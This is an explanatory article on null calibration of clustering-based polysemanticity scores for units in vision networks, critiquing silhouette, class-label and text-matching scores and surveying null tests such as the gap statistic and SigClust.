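# Null calibration of interpretability scores for units in vision networks

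## Why a unit's score needs a comparison with chance

Null calibration checks how unusual a score for part of a neural network is compared with scores computed on data that lack the property being measured. Statisticians have long made this kind of comparison, but interpretability researchers, who study what the internal parts of networks respond to, often skip it. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) notes this omission and proposes a score that includes the comparison.

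### Units and their top patches

A vision network passes an image through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output. In a convolutional network, a layer consists of channels. Each channel applies the same small filter at every position and outputs a map of numbers called activations, one per position. A high activation means the filter matched well at that position. A unit is one such channel, or one neuron in a layer without maps. Networks have many units, and the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 alone has 2,048 channels.

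Training determines what a unit responds to, and researchers usually find out what that is by looking at the images that activate the unit most. They run the network over a large image collection, record the unit's activation at every position in every image, keep the highest values, and crop out the part of the image that produced each one. These crops are the unit's top patches. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, count such dataset examples among the classic methods of visual neuroscience.

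How many patches to keep is a matter of judgement. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) took 100 for each neuron. *DUNE* (2026) explains that a larger number includes weaker activations and may pick up more of the things the unit responds to. *DUNE* also allows several patches from a single image, whereas *PURE* took only the strongest response in each image. This difference matters because two crops from one photograph will resemble each other whatever the unit is doing.

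Some units are easy to interpret. In InceptionV1, an older vision network, Olah and colleagues found units for which the images that activate them most strongly reliably show a curve at one angle. The same network also has a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. To test whether these share a hidden feature, Olah and colleagues generated synthetic images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no feature common to them all.

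A unit of this kind is polysemantic, which means that it responds to two or more unrelated features. Whether features are unrelated is a human judgment, and a network may group things in ways that people have no word for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes concepts that "appear unrelated from a human perspective". Polysemantic units make it hard to trace how a network computes anything. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

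A person who looks through 100 patches will notice the cats and the cars, but doing this for every unit in a network is impractical, so researchers use a clustering algorithm. First, an image encoder, commonly CLIP, assigns each patch an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers chosen so that similar patches lie close together. The algorithm then divides these points into groups. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains the reasoning for neurons in language models. If the inputs that strongly activate a neuron fall into several clusters, each with its own meaning, the neuron appears to be polysemantic, while a single clear cluster is evidence for one meaning. In vision, *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats each cluster of a neuron's high-activation patches as one of its typical response patterns.

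### Clusters in data that have no groups

Clustering algorithms can produce clusters even when the data contain no groups. In k-means, probably the most familiar of these algorithms, the user picks a number of clusters, say two. The algorithm places two centres among the points, assigns every point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. No step tests whether the points form a single group, so the algorithm returns two clusters even if they do.

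Dreyer and colleagues examined neurons in the second-to-last layer of their ResNet models and used k-means to split each neuron's image patches into two clusters. One neuron's patches split into lipsticks and boars. Other neurons responded to just one thing, such as lines or the structure of coral, but k-means still split their patches in two. Finding two clusters is therefore not evidence that a neuron responds to two things. Dreyer and colleagues instead ranked neurons by the average distance between patches in different clusters minus the average distance between patches in the same cluster. They interpret a large difference as a sign of clearly separated clusters with different meanings.

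K-means produces a gap between the average within-cluster and between-cluster distances even in data with no groups, so a gap can only be judged large by comparison with that baseline. If points are spread evenly along a line of length 1, k-means with two clusters cuts the line in the middle. Two points from the same half are on average one sixth apart, and two points from different halves are on average one half apart. The gap is therefore one third, and the between-cluster distance is three times the within-cluster distance. K-means chooses the cut to keep within-cluster distances small, which will inflate any measure of separation. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, the gap is smaller but doesn't disappear, and no one can guess its size without measuring it.

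Choosing the number of clusters from the data doesn't fix the argument. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* does this with the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method always chooses at least two.

### Null distributions, p-values and false positives

A raw score therefore needs a comparison with scores from data without groups. The terms for this come from statistics, and a small invented example illustrates most of them.

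Suppose a unit's patches give a gap of 0.30. The null hypothesis is that the patches form no separate groups and 0.30 is just what clustering yields on such data. To test this, a researcher makes 99 artificial versions of the patch embeddings that have no groups, runs the same clustering on each, and collects the 99 gaps, which form the null distribution. Suppose their average is 0.22, their standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is 0.04, and three of them are 0.30 or more.

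The z-score tells how many standard deviations the real score lies above the null average:

z = (0.30 − 0.22) / 0.04 = 2

The p-value is the probability of a score at least this high if the null hypothesis is true. The researcher estimates it by counting, with the real score included as one more draw:

p = (3 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.04

Including the real score keeps the p-value above zero, because 99 draws cannot justify a value of zero. The z-score and p-value need not agree exactly. A z-score of 2 would correspond to a p-value of about 0.02 if the null scores followed a bell curve, but they may not. A p-value of 0.04 means that data without groups would score this well about 4% of the time. It does not mean that the unit has a 4% chance of having no groups, because that chance also depends on how likely the unit was to have groups in the first place.

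With the customary cut-off of 0.05, the researcher would conclude that this unit's patches form groups. If they don't, the conclusion is a false positive. About one in twenty units without groups will pass this cut-off, so the number of false positives grows as more units are tested. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes an experiment that crosses three factors, with two, three and three levels. Even when no factor has any effect, the experiment has a 30% chance of at least one significant result, because there are seven effects to test and 1 − 0.95⁷ is about 0.30. At the same cut-off, a network stage with 2,048 units would produce about a hundred false positives if none of the units had grouped patches.

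The best-known demonstration of this is a brain scan of a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it what those people were feeling. For each of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal at rest, and they counted a voxel as active if its p-value fell below 0.001. Sixteen voxels passed, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance, and because neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together, false positives form clusters that look like a finding. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a cut-off of 0.25. Omitting this correction was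 common. In the journal version, they counted 260 brain-scanning studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* and found that about a quarter had not made it. The fault lay in this one omitted step, so *Go Figure* is right that people misread the study when they cite it, as they often do, as proof that brain scanning is unreliable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the comparison to methods that find plausible explanations in networks with random weights.

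### What a null keeps and what it removes

In the invented example, the researcher "makes artificial versions with no groups in them", but there are many ways to remove structure from data, and they yield different null distributions and therefore different p-values for the same unit. A null should keep everything about the real data except the structure under test. If it removes more than that, a real score can exceed the null scores because of any of the removed properties, and the researcher cannot tell which. If it removes less, some of the structure under test still contributes to the null scores, and real cases fail to stand out.

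Scoring should follow the same procedure for the real patches and the artificial versions. If the researcher tried several numbers of clusters on the real patches and kept the best score, they should do the same for each artificial version. Otherwise, part of the real score's advantage comes from being the best of more tries.

It follows that each null answers one question. Neuroscientists who record from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, have had to be explicit about this. *Drift-diffusion dynamics of hippocampal replay* concerns short bursts of activity in which neurons appear to replay a path through space, and it uses three different shuffles:

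| What the shuffle changes | What stays as it was | What a real score above it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The order of the moments within a burst | Which neurons fire together, and how much each fires in total | The order of activity matters |
| Which neuron is which | The total activity at each moment | It matters which neurons fire |
| The location that each neuron prefers | Every spike | The match between spikes and locations matters |

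Each shuffled version then went through the same analysis as the real recordings.

Grid cells, found in a nearby brain region, show what happens when the null doesn't match the question. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when the animal stands at any of a set of places that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. To identify one, researchers map where the cell fires and compute a gridness score, which is high when the map matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and matches poorly at the angles in between. To build a null distribution, Trimper, Trettel and colleagues (2017), in *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, shifted each cell's spike times by a random amount 2,000 times and rescored the cell each time. They called it a grid cell if its real score exceeded the 95th percentile of the shifted scores. This practice is still common. *Impaired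 spatial coding and neuronal hyperactivity in the medial entorhinal cortex*, for example, takes its cut-off from the 95th percentile of 115,000 shuffled scores.

The shift preserves the cell's number of spikes, the intervals between them, and the rat's path, but it removes the link between spikes and places entirely. The shifted maps therefore have no stable firing fields, regular or otherwise. A cell that fires in four or five places that don't form a lattice still has strong, stable fields, and some accidental arrangements of such fields will score fairly high on gridness. Because that score is compared only with scores from maps that have no real fields, the cell can pass and be counted as a grid cell. Savelli, Luck and Knierim (2017), in *Framing of grid cells within and beyond navigation boundaries*, object that this kind of shuffling can show that a cell's firing depends on place but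 cannot determine what pattern the firing makes.

The shuffle is a good way to test whether cells concentrate their firing in some places more than chance would, because it removes that concentration. *Irregular distribution of grid cell firing fields in rats* uses nearly the same shuffle for this test and reports the result as a z-score. A test for a lattice would need a null that keeps the number and size of the firing fields but scatters their positions.

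Savelli and colleagues used a different approach. They resampled each cell's recorded spikes at random 100 times and required a minimum gridness in at least 95 of the resulting maps, along with several checks on the geometry. Of 1,332 recorded cells, 308 passed the whole procedure. Resampling tests whether a grid is stable, since it screens out grids that depend on a few chance spikes but leaves the fields where they are. A cell whose fields happened to form a fixed, roughly triangular pattern would pass the resampling every time, so the geometric checks have to rule out such cells.

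Trimper and colleagues showed that such tests can go badly wrong, using data where the right answer was known. They paired replay events from the hippocampus of some rats with grid-cell activity recorded from other rats at other times, so no real coordination between the two could exist. Some of the methods they adapted from earlier studies, which included shuffles, still reported coordinated replay in a significant proportion of the pairings. Stricter criteria for replay and a minimum number of spikes eliminated many of these false detections.

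It is easy to make the same mistake with a unit in a vision network. Suppose the null for its clusters consists of patches drawn at random from the image collection. These patches don't reflect any of the unit's preferences. If the unit's real patches score differently, that shows the unit is selective, which few people doubted, but not whether its preferences divide into separate groups. A null for polysemanticity would have to resemble the patches of an equally selective unit that responds to only one thing, and such a null is much harder to make.

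## Computing a clustering-based score for one unit

The Polysemanticity Index (PSI) of Gupta and Kumar starts from three raw scores for each channel of a ResNet-50. S is high when the channel's top patches fall into well-separated clusters, Q is high when those clusters match the class labels of the photographs, and D is high when each cluster has one text description that fits it clearly better than any other. Gupta and Kumar then compare each raw score with its own null distribution and multiply the three results. The raw scores need to be examined before this comparison because several steps in computing them can create clusters, or make clusters look meaningful, regardless of what the channel responds to.

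### Choosing and cropping the patches

The photographs come from Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small images in 200 classes, which Gupta and Kumar enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. For each channel they kept the 50 strongest activations, with no limit on how many could come from one photograph. In the last stage of ResNet-50, an image of this size yields a map of 7 by 7 positions, so one photograph could in principle supply 49 of the 50. Even five or six near-copies from one photograph will form a tight cluster.

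Keeping only the strongest responses can also split one feature into two clusters. Suppose a channel responds to lines that radiate from a centre. Its 50 strongest responses might all come from bicycle wheels and dandelions, because the collection has many sharp photographs of both, while umbrellas and spider webs fall just below the cut. The patches then form two separate groups because the images that would have filled the space between them are missing. The method may also make the opposite error, as Gupta and Kumar acknowledge, by missing features that activate a channel only moderately. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which studies language models, uses a wider sample. It divides the top 1% of activations into 1,000 narrow bands and takes one text excerpt from each.

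The ranking of channels by PSI can change substantially with the number of patches. Gupta and Kumar's ranking from 50 patches had a correlation of only 0.42 with their ranking from 40 patches and 0.21 with their ranking from 10, where 1 would mean an identical order. The 40 patches were the strongest of the 50, so removing the weakest fifth changed most of the order. Some of the disagreement may come from random variation in the null distributions, which use only 20 draws each. Still, these correlations are hard to reconcile with Gupta and Kumar's description of the rankings as robust.

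The next choice is how much of the photograph to crop. A channel's value at one position depends on a limited square of the input, its receptive field, and PSI's definition of a patch is a square of that size around the position. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derived a formula for the side of this square. If layer l has a filter of width k_l and moves it in steps of s_l, then

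r = 1 + Σ_l (k_l − 1) × s_1 × s_2 × … × s_(l−1)

Each layer widens the receptive field by its filter width minus one, multiplied by the strides of all earlier layers, so receptive fields grow quickly with depth. Araujo and colleagues list a receptive field of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 in the software library that accompanies their paper. This is more than twice the width of a 224-pixel image, so a crop of that size centred anywhere in the image contains all of it. Gupta and Kumar give no crop size in pixels, but if they applied their definition literally, their "patches" for the last stage are entire photographs.

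Much of that area hardly affects the channel. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that a unit's sensitivity to its input follows a bell curve and that the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A full-size crop therefore includes background, and clustering may group the crops by that background. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon in photographs that also contain objects such as airplanes or boats. When they compared these photographs using the whole layer's activations, the unrelated objects increased the distances between the photographs.

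Dreyer and colleagues crop more tightly. They trace which pixels contributed to the neuron's activation, smooth the result, and crop to the region above a small threshold. They leave the rest of the crop visible because the image encoder that processes it may have been trained on few images with parts blacked out.

### Turning patches into vectors

PSI resizes each patch and passes it through the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with their captions. The version here, ViT-B/32, outputs 512 numbers. Dividing them by the vector's length gives

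z = f(p) / ‖f(p)‖

where p is the patch and f is the encoder. Every z has length 1, so two patches differ only in direction, and the cosine distance between them is 1 − z·z′. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles.

CLIP's categories may differ from those of the network under study. One neuron in Dreyer and colleagues' ResNet-50 seems to respond to triangular shapes, which appear in toy windmills and in dogs' ears. CLIP groups the dogs separately from the windmills, so a score based on CLIP would count this neuron as polysemantic. An encoder trained without captions, such as DINOv2, would also have its own categories, though they would differ from CLIP's. The choice of encoder affects more than S. CLIP recognises common objects well, so clusters in its space will tend to match object classes, and D compares the same vectors with CLIP's own text embeddings.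 High values of S, Q and D on one channel are therefore less independent than results from three separate tests.

### Clusters and the silhouette

For a chosen number of clusters, k-means looks for the division that minimises the total distance between the patches and the centres of their clusters:

Σ_j Σ_(i in cluster j) d(z_i, c_j)

Here c_j is the centre of cluster j, and Gupta and Kumar use cosine distance for d. K-means can produce different clusters from different starting centres. As Gupta and Kumar acknowledge, it also assumes compact, convex clusters, so it will split a long curved band of patches. It assigns every patch to a cluster, even patches that fit none of them. *DUNE* instead uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions, determines their number from the data, and leaves ambiguous points unassigned.

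Gupta and Kumar run k-means with two, three, four and five clusters and compare the results by their silhouettes. Rousseeuw (1987), in *Silhouettes*, introduced this measure to help judge the quality of a clustering. For a patch i, let a(i) be its average distance to the other patches in its cluster. Let b(i) be its average distance to the patches of another cluster, taking whichever other cluster makes this smallest. Then

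s(i) = (b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

A value near 1 means that the patch lies much closer to its own cluster than to any other, 0 means that it lies between two clusters, and a negative value means that it would fit better elsewhere. A patch alone in its cluster gets 0 by convention. The mean of s(i) over all 50 patches is the silhouette of the division, and S is the best of the four means:

S = max(0, silhouette with 2 clusters, …, silhouette with 5 clusters)

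K-means assigns each patch to its nearest centre, so the mean is rarely negative and the zero in this formula rarely affects the result. In practice S is the largest of four positive numbers, so it tends to be higher than a single try would give.

Rousseeuw also suggested choosing the number of clusters with the largest mean silhouette, which compares divisions of the same data. PSI instead uses the largest value as evidence and compares it across channels. Rousseeuw warned against accepting a high mean at face value and gave an example with eight points, seven identical and one far away. Splitting them into two clusters gives a mean silhouette of 7/8, or 0.88, because the seven score 1 and the lone point scores 0. With 49 near-identical patches and one odd one, the mean would approach 0.98. The formula for S sets no minimum cluster size, so a single odd patch can make a channel appear to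 have a second meaning.

### Evenly spread points on a line

How high can a silhouette be when there are no clusters at all? The evenly filled line that k-means cuts in the middle gives an exact answer. Let it run from 0 to 1, and take a point x in the left half. Its average distance to the points of its own half is

a(x) = x² + (½ − x)²

Its average distance to the right half is its distance to the middle of that half, which lies at ¾:

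b(x) = ¾ − x

Within the left half b is never smaller than a, so

s(x) = (b − a) / b = (½ − 2x²) / (¾ − x)

This is 0.67 at the outer end of the line, rises to 0.76 near x = 0.19, and falls to 0 at the cut. The right half mirrors the left, so the mean over the left half is the mean over the whole line. Writing u for ¾ − x,

S = 2 ∫ (3 − 2u − 5/(8u)) du, from u = ¼ to u = ¾

S = 2 − (5/4) ln 3 ≈ 0.63

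The same calculation for three, four and five equal pieces gives 0.59, 0.57 and 0.56. PSI's rule would therefore choose two clusters and report 0.63. Gupta and Kumar found that most high-scoring channels in the last stage have their best silhouette at two or three clusters, which they take as support for polysemantic units splitting into a few distinct concepts. The line also has its best silhouette at two clusters, even though it contains no distinct concepts.

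Kaufman and Rousseeuw proposed a verbal scale for mean silhouettes in 1990, and people still use it. According to the programming site Baeldung, a mean above 0.70 indicates a strong structure and one from 0.51 to 0.70 a reasonable one. Hyperskill, a programming course site, adds that a structure with a mean between 0.26 and 0.50 might be artificial. *Using sequence analysis to test if human life histories are coherent strategies* puts the boundary for a strong structure at about 0.75 and treats all the cut-offs as rules of thumb. Under either version, the evenly filled line has a "reasonable" structure, with a mean silhouette well above the range where clusters might be artificial.

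Cosine distance makes the problem worse. For vectors of length 1, it equals half the squared ordinary distance, and squaring stretches the large distances between clusters more than the small ones within them. For points spread evenly along a short arc, the silhouette at x becomes

s(x) = (½ − x) / (1/48 + (¾ − x)²)

and its mean is about 0.79. If the silhouette uses the same distance as the clustering, points with no clusters can thus reach the "strong" band.

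Unlike points on a line, CLIP's vectors have 512 dimensions. When points scatter in many directions, the distances between them become more alike and silhouettes shrink. Suppose two groups of points scatter equally and independently in all 512 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Two points from the same group are typically √(2 × 512) = 32 apart. If the centres of the groups are also 32 apart, two points from different groups are typically √(32² + 32²), or about 45, apart. The groups do not overlap, since their centres are 32 standard deviations apart, but the silhouette is only 1 − 32/45 ≈ 0.29, in the band for structure that "might be artificial".

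Patch embeddings fall between these two cases, because they vary much more in some directions than in others. A channel whose patches vary mainly along one direction, such as from close-up to distant views, may get a higher S than a channel with two unrelated meanings and a lot of variety within each. *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) computes a ceiling, often well below 1, on the mean silhouette for a given dataset. A researcher can use this ceiling to see how close a score comes to the best possible, but not how high the score would have been without clusters.

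### Matching clusters to class labels

Q measures how well the clusters agree with the classes of the photographs. It uses normalized mutual information (NMI), which relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a share p_j of the patches is in cluster j, the entropy of the clusters is H(l) = −Σ p_j log p_j. It is 0 when all patches are in one cluster and largest when the clusters are equal in size. The entropy of the classes, H(y), has the same form. The mutual information I(y; l) is the amount by which knowing a patch's class reduces the uncertainty about its cluster:

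I(y; l) = Σ p(y, l) log [ p(y, l) / (p(y) p(l)) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of a class and a cluster. NMI divides this by the average of the two entropies:

Q = 2 I(y; l) / (H(y) + H(l))

The result is 1 when clusters and classes coincide exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. However, the zero holds for shares in a large population, and 50 patches from up to 200 classes are a long way from that. Suppose every patch comes from a different class and k-means splits them into two halves for no good reason. Each class then has one patch, so the class determines the cluster completely, and I(y; l) equals H(l), which is ln 2. With H(y) = ln 50,

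Q = 2 ln 2 / (ln 50 + ln 2) ≈ 0.30

With five equal clusters, also arbitrary, Q rises to 0.58. Suppose instead that a channel really responds to dogs and cars, its patches are spread evenly over five breeds of dog and five types of car, and k-means separates the dogs from the cars perfectly. Its Q is 2 ln 2 / (ln 10 + ln 2), or 0.46, which is lower than the score for the arbitrary split into five.

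Using class labels can also miss a real difference between clusters. If all of a channel's patches come from one class, H(y) and the mutual information are both 0, so Q is 0 however distinct the clusters are. For example, a channel that responds to the faces and the legs of a single breed would score 0. Coarser labels, such as "animal" and "vehicle", would bring the dogs-and-cars channel closer to 1, but somebody has to decide which classes belong together. That is close to deciding which features are related, which the score is supposed to measure.

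### Matching clusters to text

Gupta and Kumar introduced D to catch distinctions finer than the class labels. They combined the 200 class names with 67 generic concepts and put each of the 267 into six sentence templates, which gives 1,602 prompts. CLIP's text encoder turns each prompt into a vector. For each cluster they average the patch vectors, compute the cosine similarity between this average and every prompt, and subtract the second-highest similarity from the highest. D is the mean of these gaps over the clusters:

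Δ_j = (highest similarity for cluster j) − (second-highest similarity for cluster j)

D = (Δ_1 + … + Δ_K) / K, where K is the number of clusters

For instance, if one cluster's two best similarities are 0.31 and 0.26 and another's are 0.29 and 0.28, the gaps are 0.05 and 0.01, and D is 0.03.

Gupta and Kumar interpret a high D as a sign that each cluster has a clear name and that the clusters are distinct. The formula supports only the first part of this interpretation, because it doesn't compare the clusters with one another. If the best prompt for both clusters is "dog" and no other prompt comes close, both gaps are large and D is high, even though the clusters have the same name.

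The gap also depends on which words are on the list. Adding "couch" to a list that has "sofa" would shrink the gap for a cluster of sofas without changing the patches. The templates may also shrink it, since two versions of the same concept can take first and second place. Gupta and Kumar show a channel that responds consistently to dog faces but has a low D. They attribute the low score to weak differences between its clusters, which contain different poses, but the list also has several dog breeds with similar names, which could produce the same result. When they replaced the text encoder with another from the CLIP family and rescored 200 channels, the two sets of D scores had a rank correlation of about 0.21.

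A researcher can avoid a fixed list of concepts by using a model that handles both images and text to name what the images show. *CFM* (2026) does this with a score devised by Yu and colleagues. A mask hides the regions of each image where the unit is inactive, and the model names the concepts in what remains. The score is an entropy, which is low for a unit with one concept. The masks work only if the unit's activations line up with objects in the image. In vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of tokens, activations often don't, and *CFM* describes the masked version of the score as unreliable for ordinary neurons in these models.

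### PURE and SPICE

PURE, the 2024 method of Dreyer and colleagues, forms its clusters without an image encoder. It represents each image by the lower-layer units that drove the neuron, on the assumption that different meanings reach a neuron by different routes. For neuron k and a unit i in the layer below, the attribution is

R_i = A_i × ∂A_k/∂A_i

where A_i is the activation of unit i and the derivative tells how strongly A_k would respond to a small change in it. If the neuron simply adds up weighted inputs, the derivative is the weight, and R_i is the amount that unit i contributed. The list of R_i for all lower units takes the place of the CLIP vector. Dreyer and colleagues compute it for each of a neuron's top images, split the lists into two clusters with k-means, and treat each cluster's centre as a "virtual neuron" with one meaning. They assign a new image to whichever centre is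 nearer.

Clustering the attributions avoids using CLIP's categories to form the clusters, but it introduces its own artefacts. Two neurons had many top images from a single class, lacewings for one and buckeyes for the other. The attributions for images of the same class were so similar that k-means grouped them together, and the clusters no longer agreed with CLIP's. Fixing the number of clusters at two is also a problem, because at least two of the neurons that Dreyer and colleagues show seem to have three meanings.

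PURE uses no null. Dreyer and colleagues measured the CLIP distances within and between its clusters and compared them with those from other clustering methods. PURE separated the images better than clustering the layer's activations did, and nearly as well as clustering DINOv2 embeddings. This is good evidence that attributions are a better basis for clustering than activations, at least when similarity is measured with CLIP. The comparison doesn't show how many neurons are polysemantic, because every method had to split every neuron. Dreyer and colleagues report that clustering improved the distances for most neurons in ResNet-50, and by a larger margin for a few hundred of the 2,048. Without a null, there is no principled threshold for separating these few hundred from the rest.

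*SPICE* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) sets the number of clusters for each neuron automatically instead of using a fixed count. It also avoids architecture-specific rules for tracing contributions, so it can handle both convolutional networks and transformers, and Lee and colleagues use it to compare polysemanticity across the two. Their abstract describes no null distribution, and an automatic count doesn't replace one. Choosing the count with the largest silhouette can never return a single cluster. Even if the rule in *SPICE* can, some threshold decides between one cluster and two, and the share of single-meaning neurons that cross it by chance is unknown until someone measures it. That share may differ between a convolutional network and a transformer, so their average cluster counts could differ even if their neurons were equally polysemantic.

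## Testing whether the clusters are tighter than chance

To judge a silhouette, a researcher needs to know what silhouettes the same procedure gives when the patches form a single group. For PSI, this means making artificial sets of 50 vectors that form a single group but otherwise resemble the real embeddings, including in how much and in which directions they vary. Statisticians have proposed several ways to make such data, which differ mainly in the shape they assume for a single group.

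### The gap statistic

Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed comparing the tightness of clusters with the tightness expected in reference data. They measure tightness for k clusters by

W_k = Σ_r D_r / (2 n_r)

where n_r is the number of points in cluster r and D_r adds up the distances between all pairs of points in that cluster, counting each pair twice. With squared distances, W_k is the total squared distance from the points to the centres of their clusters. It falls as k grows whether or not the data have groups, so the method measures how much faster it falls than in data without any:

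1. Cluster the real data with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and compute log W_k each time.
2. Draw B reference datasets of the same size that have no groups, and cluster each of them in the same way.
3. For each k, let Gap(k) be the average log W_k of the reference datasets minus the log W_k of the real data.
4. Let s_k be the standard deviation of the reference values at k, multiplied by √(1 + 1/B) to allow for the limited number of draws.
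5. Choose the smallest k for which Gap(k) ≥ Gap(k+1) − s_(k+1).

The last step adds another cluster only if doing so improves the gap by more than random variation would. Because the comparison starts at k = 1, the method can return a single cluster, which the silhouette cannot.

The reference data come from one of two distributions. In the simpler one, each coordinate varies independently and uniformly between its lowest and highest observed values. The other is uniform over a box aligned with the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most.

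The choice of box matters whenever coordinates rise and fall together. Suppose the data lie evenly along the diagonal of a square. Each coordinate is then spread evenly across the square's width, so the simple box is the whole square. The diagonal and the square have the same total squared distance from their centres, so Gap(1) is zero. Splitting in two reduces W to a quarter of its value for the diagonal, but only to five eighths for the square. Gap(2) is therefore ln(0.625/0.25) ≈ 0.92, and with enough points the rule returns at least two clusters even though the line has none. The aligned box is the diagonal itself, so this false gap disappears.

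Many of the 512 coordinates of image embeddings vary together. Points drawn from the simple box would instead scatter in all 512 directions and lie at nearly equal distances from one another, so almost any real set of patches would look clustered by comparison. *A Data-Driven Approach to Estimating the Number of Clusters in Hierarchical Clustering* (2016) recommends the simple box because it often performs better. The box may work better for data with few, weakly related features, but it is a poor choice for embeddings.

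The gap statistic also has faults that don't depend on the box used to generate its reference data. *A comparison of Gap statistic definitions with and without logarithm function* (2011) cites earlier findings that the method tends to report too many clusters and may fail when clusters differ in density. One proposed remedy was to draw the reference data from a normal distribution.

### A single Gaussian cloud

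SigClust, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2008, takes this approach. It defines a single group as a sample from one Gaussian distribution, a bell-shaped cloud that may be longer in some directions than others. The test splits the data into two clusters. Its test statistic, the cluster index, is the variation within those clusters divided by the total variation, so a lower index means tighter clusters.

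Shifting or rotating the data doesn't change the index, so its null distribution depends only on the variances along the principal directions, known as eigenvalues. The procedure computes the index of the real data and estimates the eigenvalues. It then simulates many Gaussian datasets with those variances, splits each in two with k-means, and finds how often a simulated index is as low as the real one.

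Huang, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*, derived the index that a very large Gaussian sample would have:

index = 1 − (2/π) × λ_1 / (λ_1 + … + λ_d)

where λ_1 is the largest eigenvalue and d the number of dimensions. In one dimension this is 0.36, so splitting a single bell curve in two removes 64% of its variation. A long, thin cloud has an index close to this, whereas a round cloud in many dimensions has an index close to 1.

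The evenly filled line has an index of 0.25, well below 0.36, so SigClust would reject the hypothesis of a single group. Huang and colleagues accept this consequence. A significant result shows that the data don't come from one Gaussian, which is weaker than showing that they form separate groups. A set of patches that runs evenly from close-up to distant views could also give a significant result.

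The formula also shows why the eigenvalues matter. Huang and colleagues simulated 100 datasets, each a single Gaussian cloud of 100 points in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the others. At a cut-off of 0.05, the original SigClust wrongly found clusters in all 100. It estimates a noise level and raises every smaller eigenvalue to that level. With only 100 points, about 900 of the estimated eigenvalues are zero, and the others account for all the variance. Raising the zeros to 1 nearly doubles the total, from about 1,100 to about 2,000. The long direction then seems to hold 5.5% of the variance instead of 9%, so the clouds that SigClust generates for comparison are too round, and the data look clustered beside them.

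Huang and colleagues tried subtracting a constant from the large eigenvalues so that the eigenvalues had the correct total. This removed the false positives in that example, but when the long direction had a variance of only 10, it gave 70 false positives in 100 datasets, while the original method gave none. They recommend a combined version, which simulates both clouds and keeps the lower index. Across 31 settings, the combined version never gave more than 5 false positives in 100 at the 0.05 cut-off, though in one setting 19 of the 100 p-values fell below 0.10.

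These choices can reverse a conclusion about real data. For two subtypes of brain tumour, the p-value was 0.93 with the plain sample covariance, about 0.00000001 with the original method and 0.00008 with the combined one.

### A single peak of any shape

A unit with one meaning need not have a Gaussian cloud of patches. Helgeson and Bair (2016), in *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution*, require only that a single group has one peak. They build the null separately for each feature, meaning each coordinate of the data, and then restore the correlations:

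1. Scale each feature to a variance of 1 and place a small bell curve on every observed value. The sum of these curves is a kernel density estimate, a smoothed picture of how the values are distributed.
2. Widen the curves until the estimate has only one peak, and call the smallest sufficient width h.
3. To make an artificial value, pick an observed value x at random, add normal noise with standard deviation h, and divide by √(1 + h²) to bring the variance back to 1.
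4. When every feature has its artificial values, multiply them by a matrix that gives them the covariance estimated from the real data.
5. Cluster the artificial data as before and compute the cluster index. Repeat all this 1,000 times.

The p-value is the share of artificial datasets whose index is at least as low as the real one. Helgeson and Bair's printed formula reverses this inequality, which would give small p-values to loose clusters, so anyone implementing the test from the formula needs to flip the inequality.

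One of their simulations is especially relevant to CLIP vectors, which have length 1 and so lie on a sphere. They placed 1,000 points at random on a sphere in five dimensions and repeated this to make 100 datasets. Their own test gave false positives on 7 of them, close to the expected 5, while SigClust gave false positives on 41 with the sample covariance and 83 with its original estimate. In 512 dimensions, points spread evenly over a sphere look much more like a Gaussian cloud. But the vectors for one unit's patches occupy only a small part of the sphere and vary mainly in a few directions, so SigClust may still give too many false positives.

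The single-peak test sometimes finds clusters that don't exist. It did so in 12 of 50 datasets with 50 evenly spread features and 25 normal ones, though the competing tests did worse. When data have many features, Helgeson and Bair first keep only those that differ between the two clusters, but they don't apply this selection to the artificial datasets. This gives the real data an advantage, although it did no visible harm in their simulations, where the test found no clusters in any of 30 such datasets that had none.

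There is no universal reference that would avoid these problems. Helgeson and Bair cite a proof by Tibshirani and colleagues that, except in degenerate cases, no single-peaked distribution in several dimensions is the worst case for all the others.

### Fifty points in 512 dimensions

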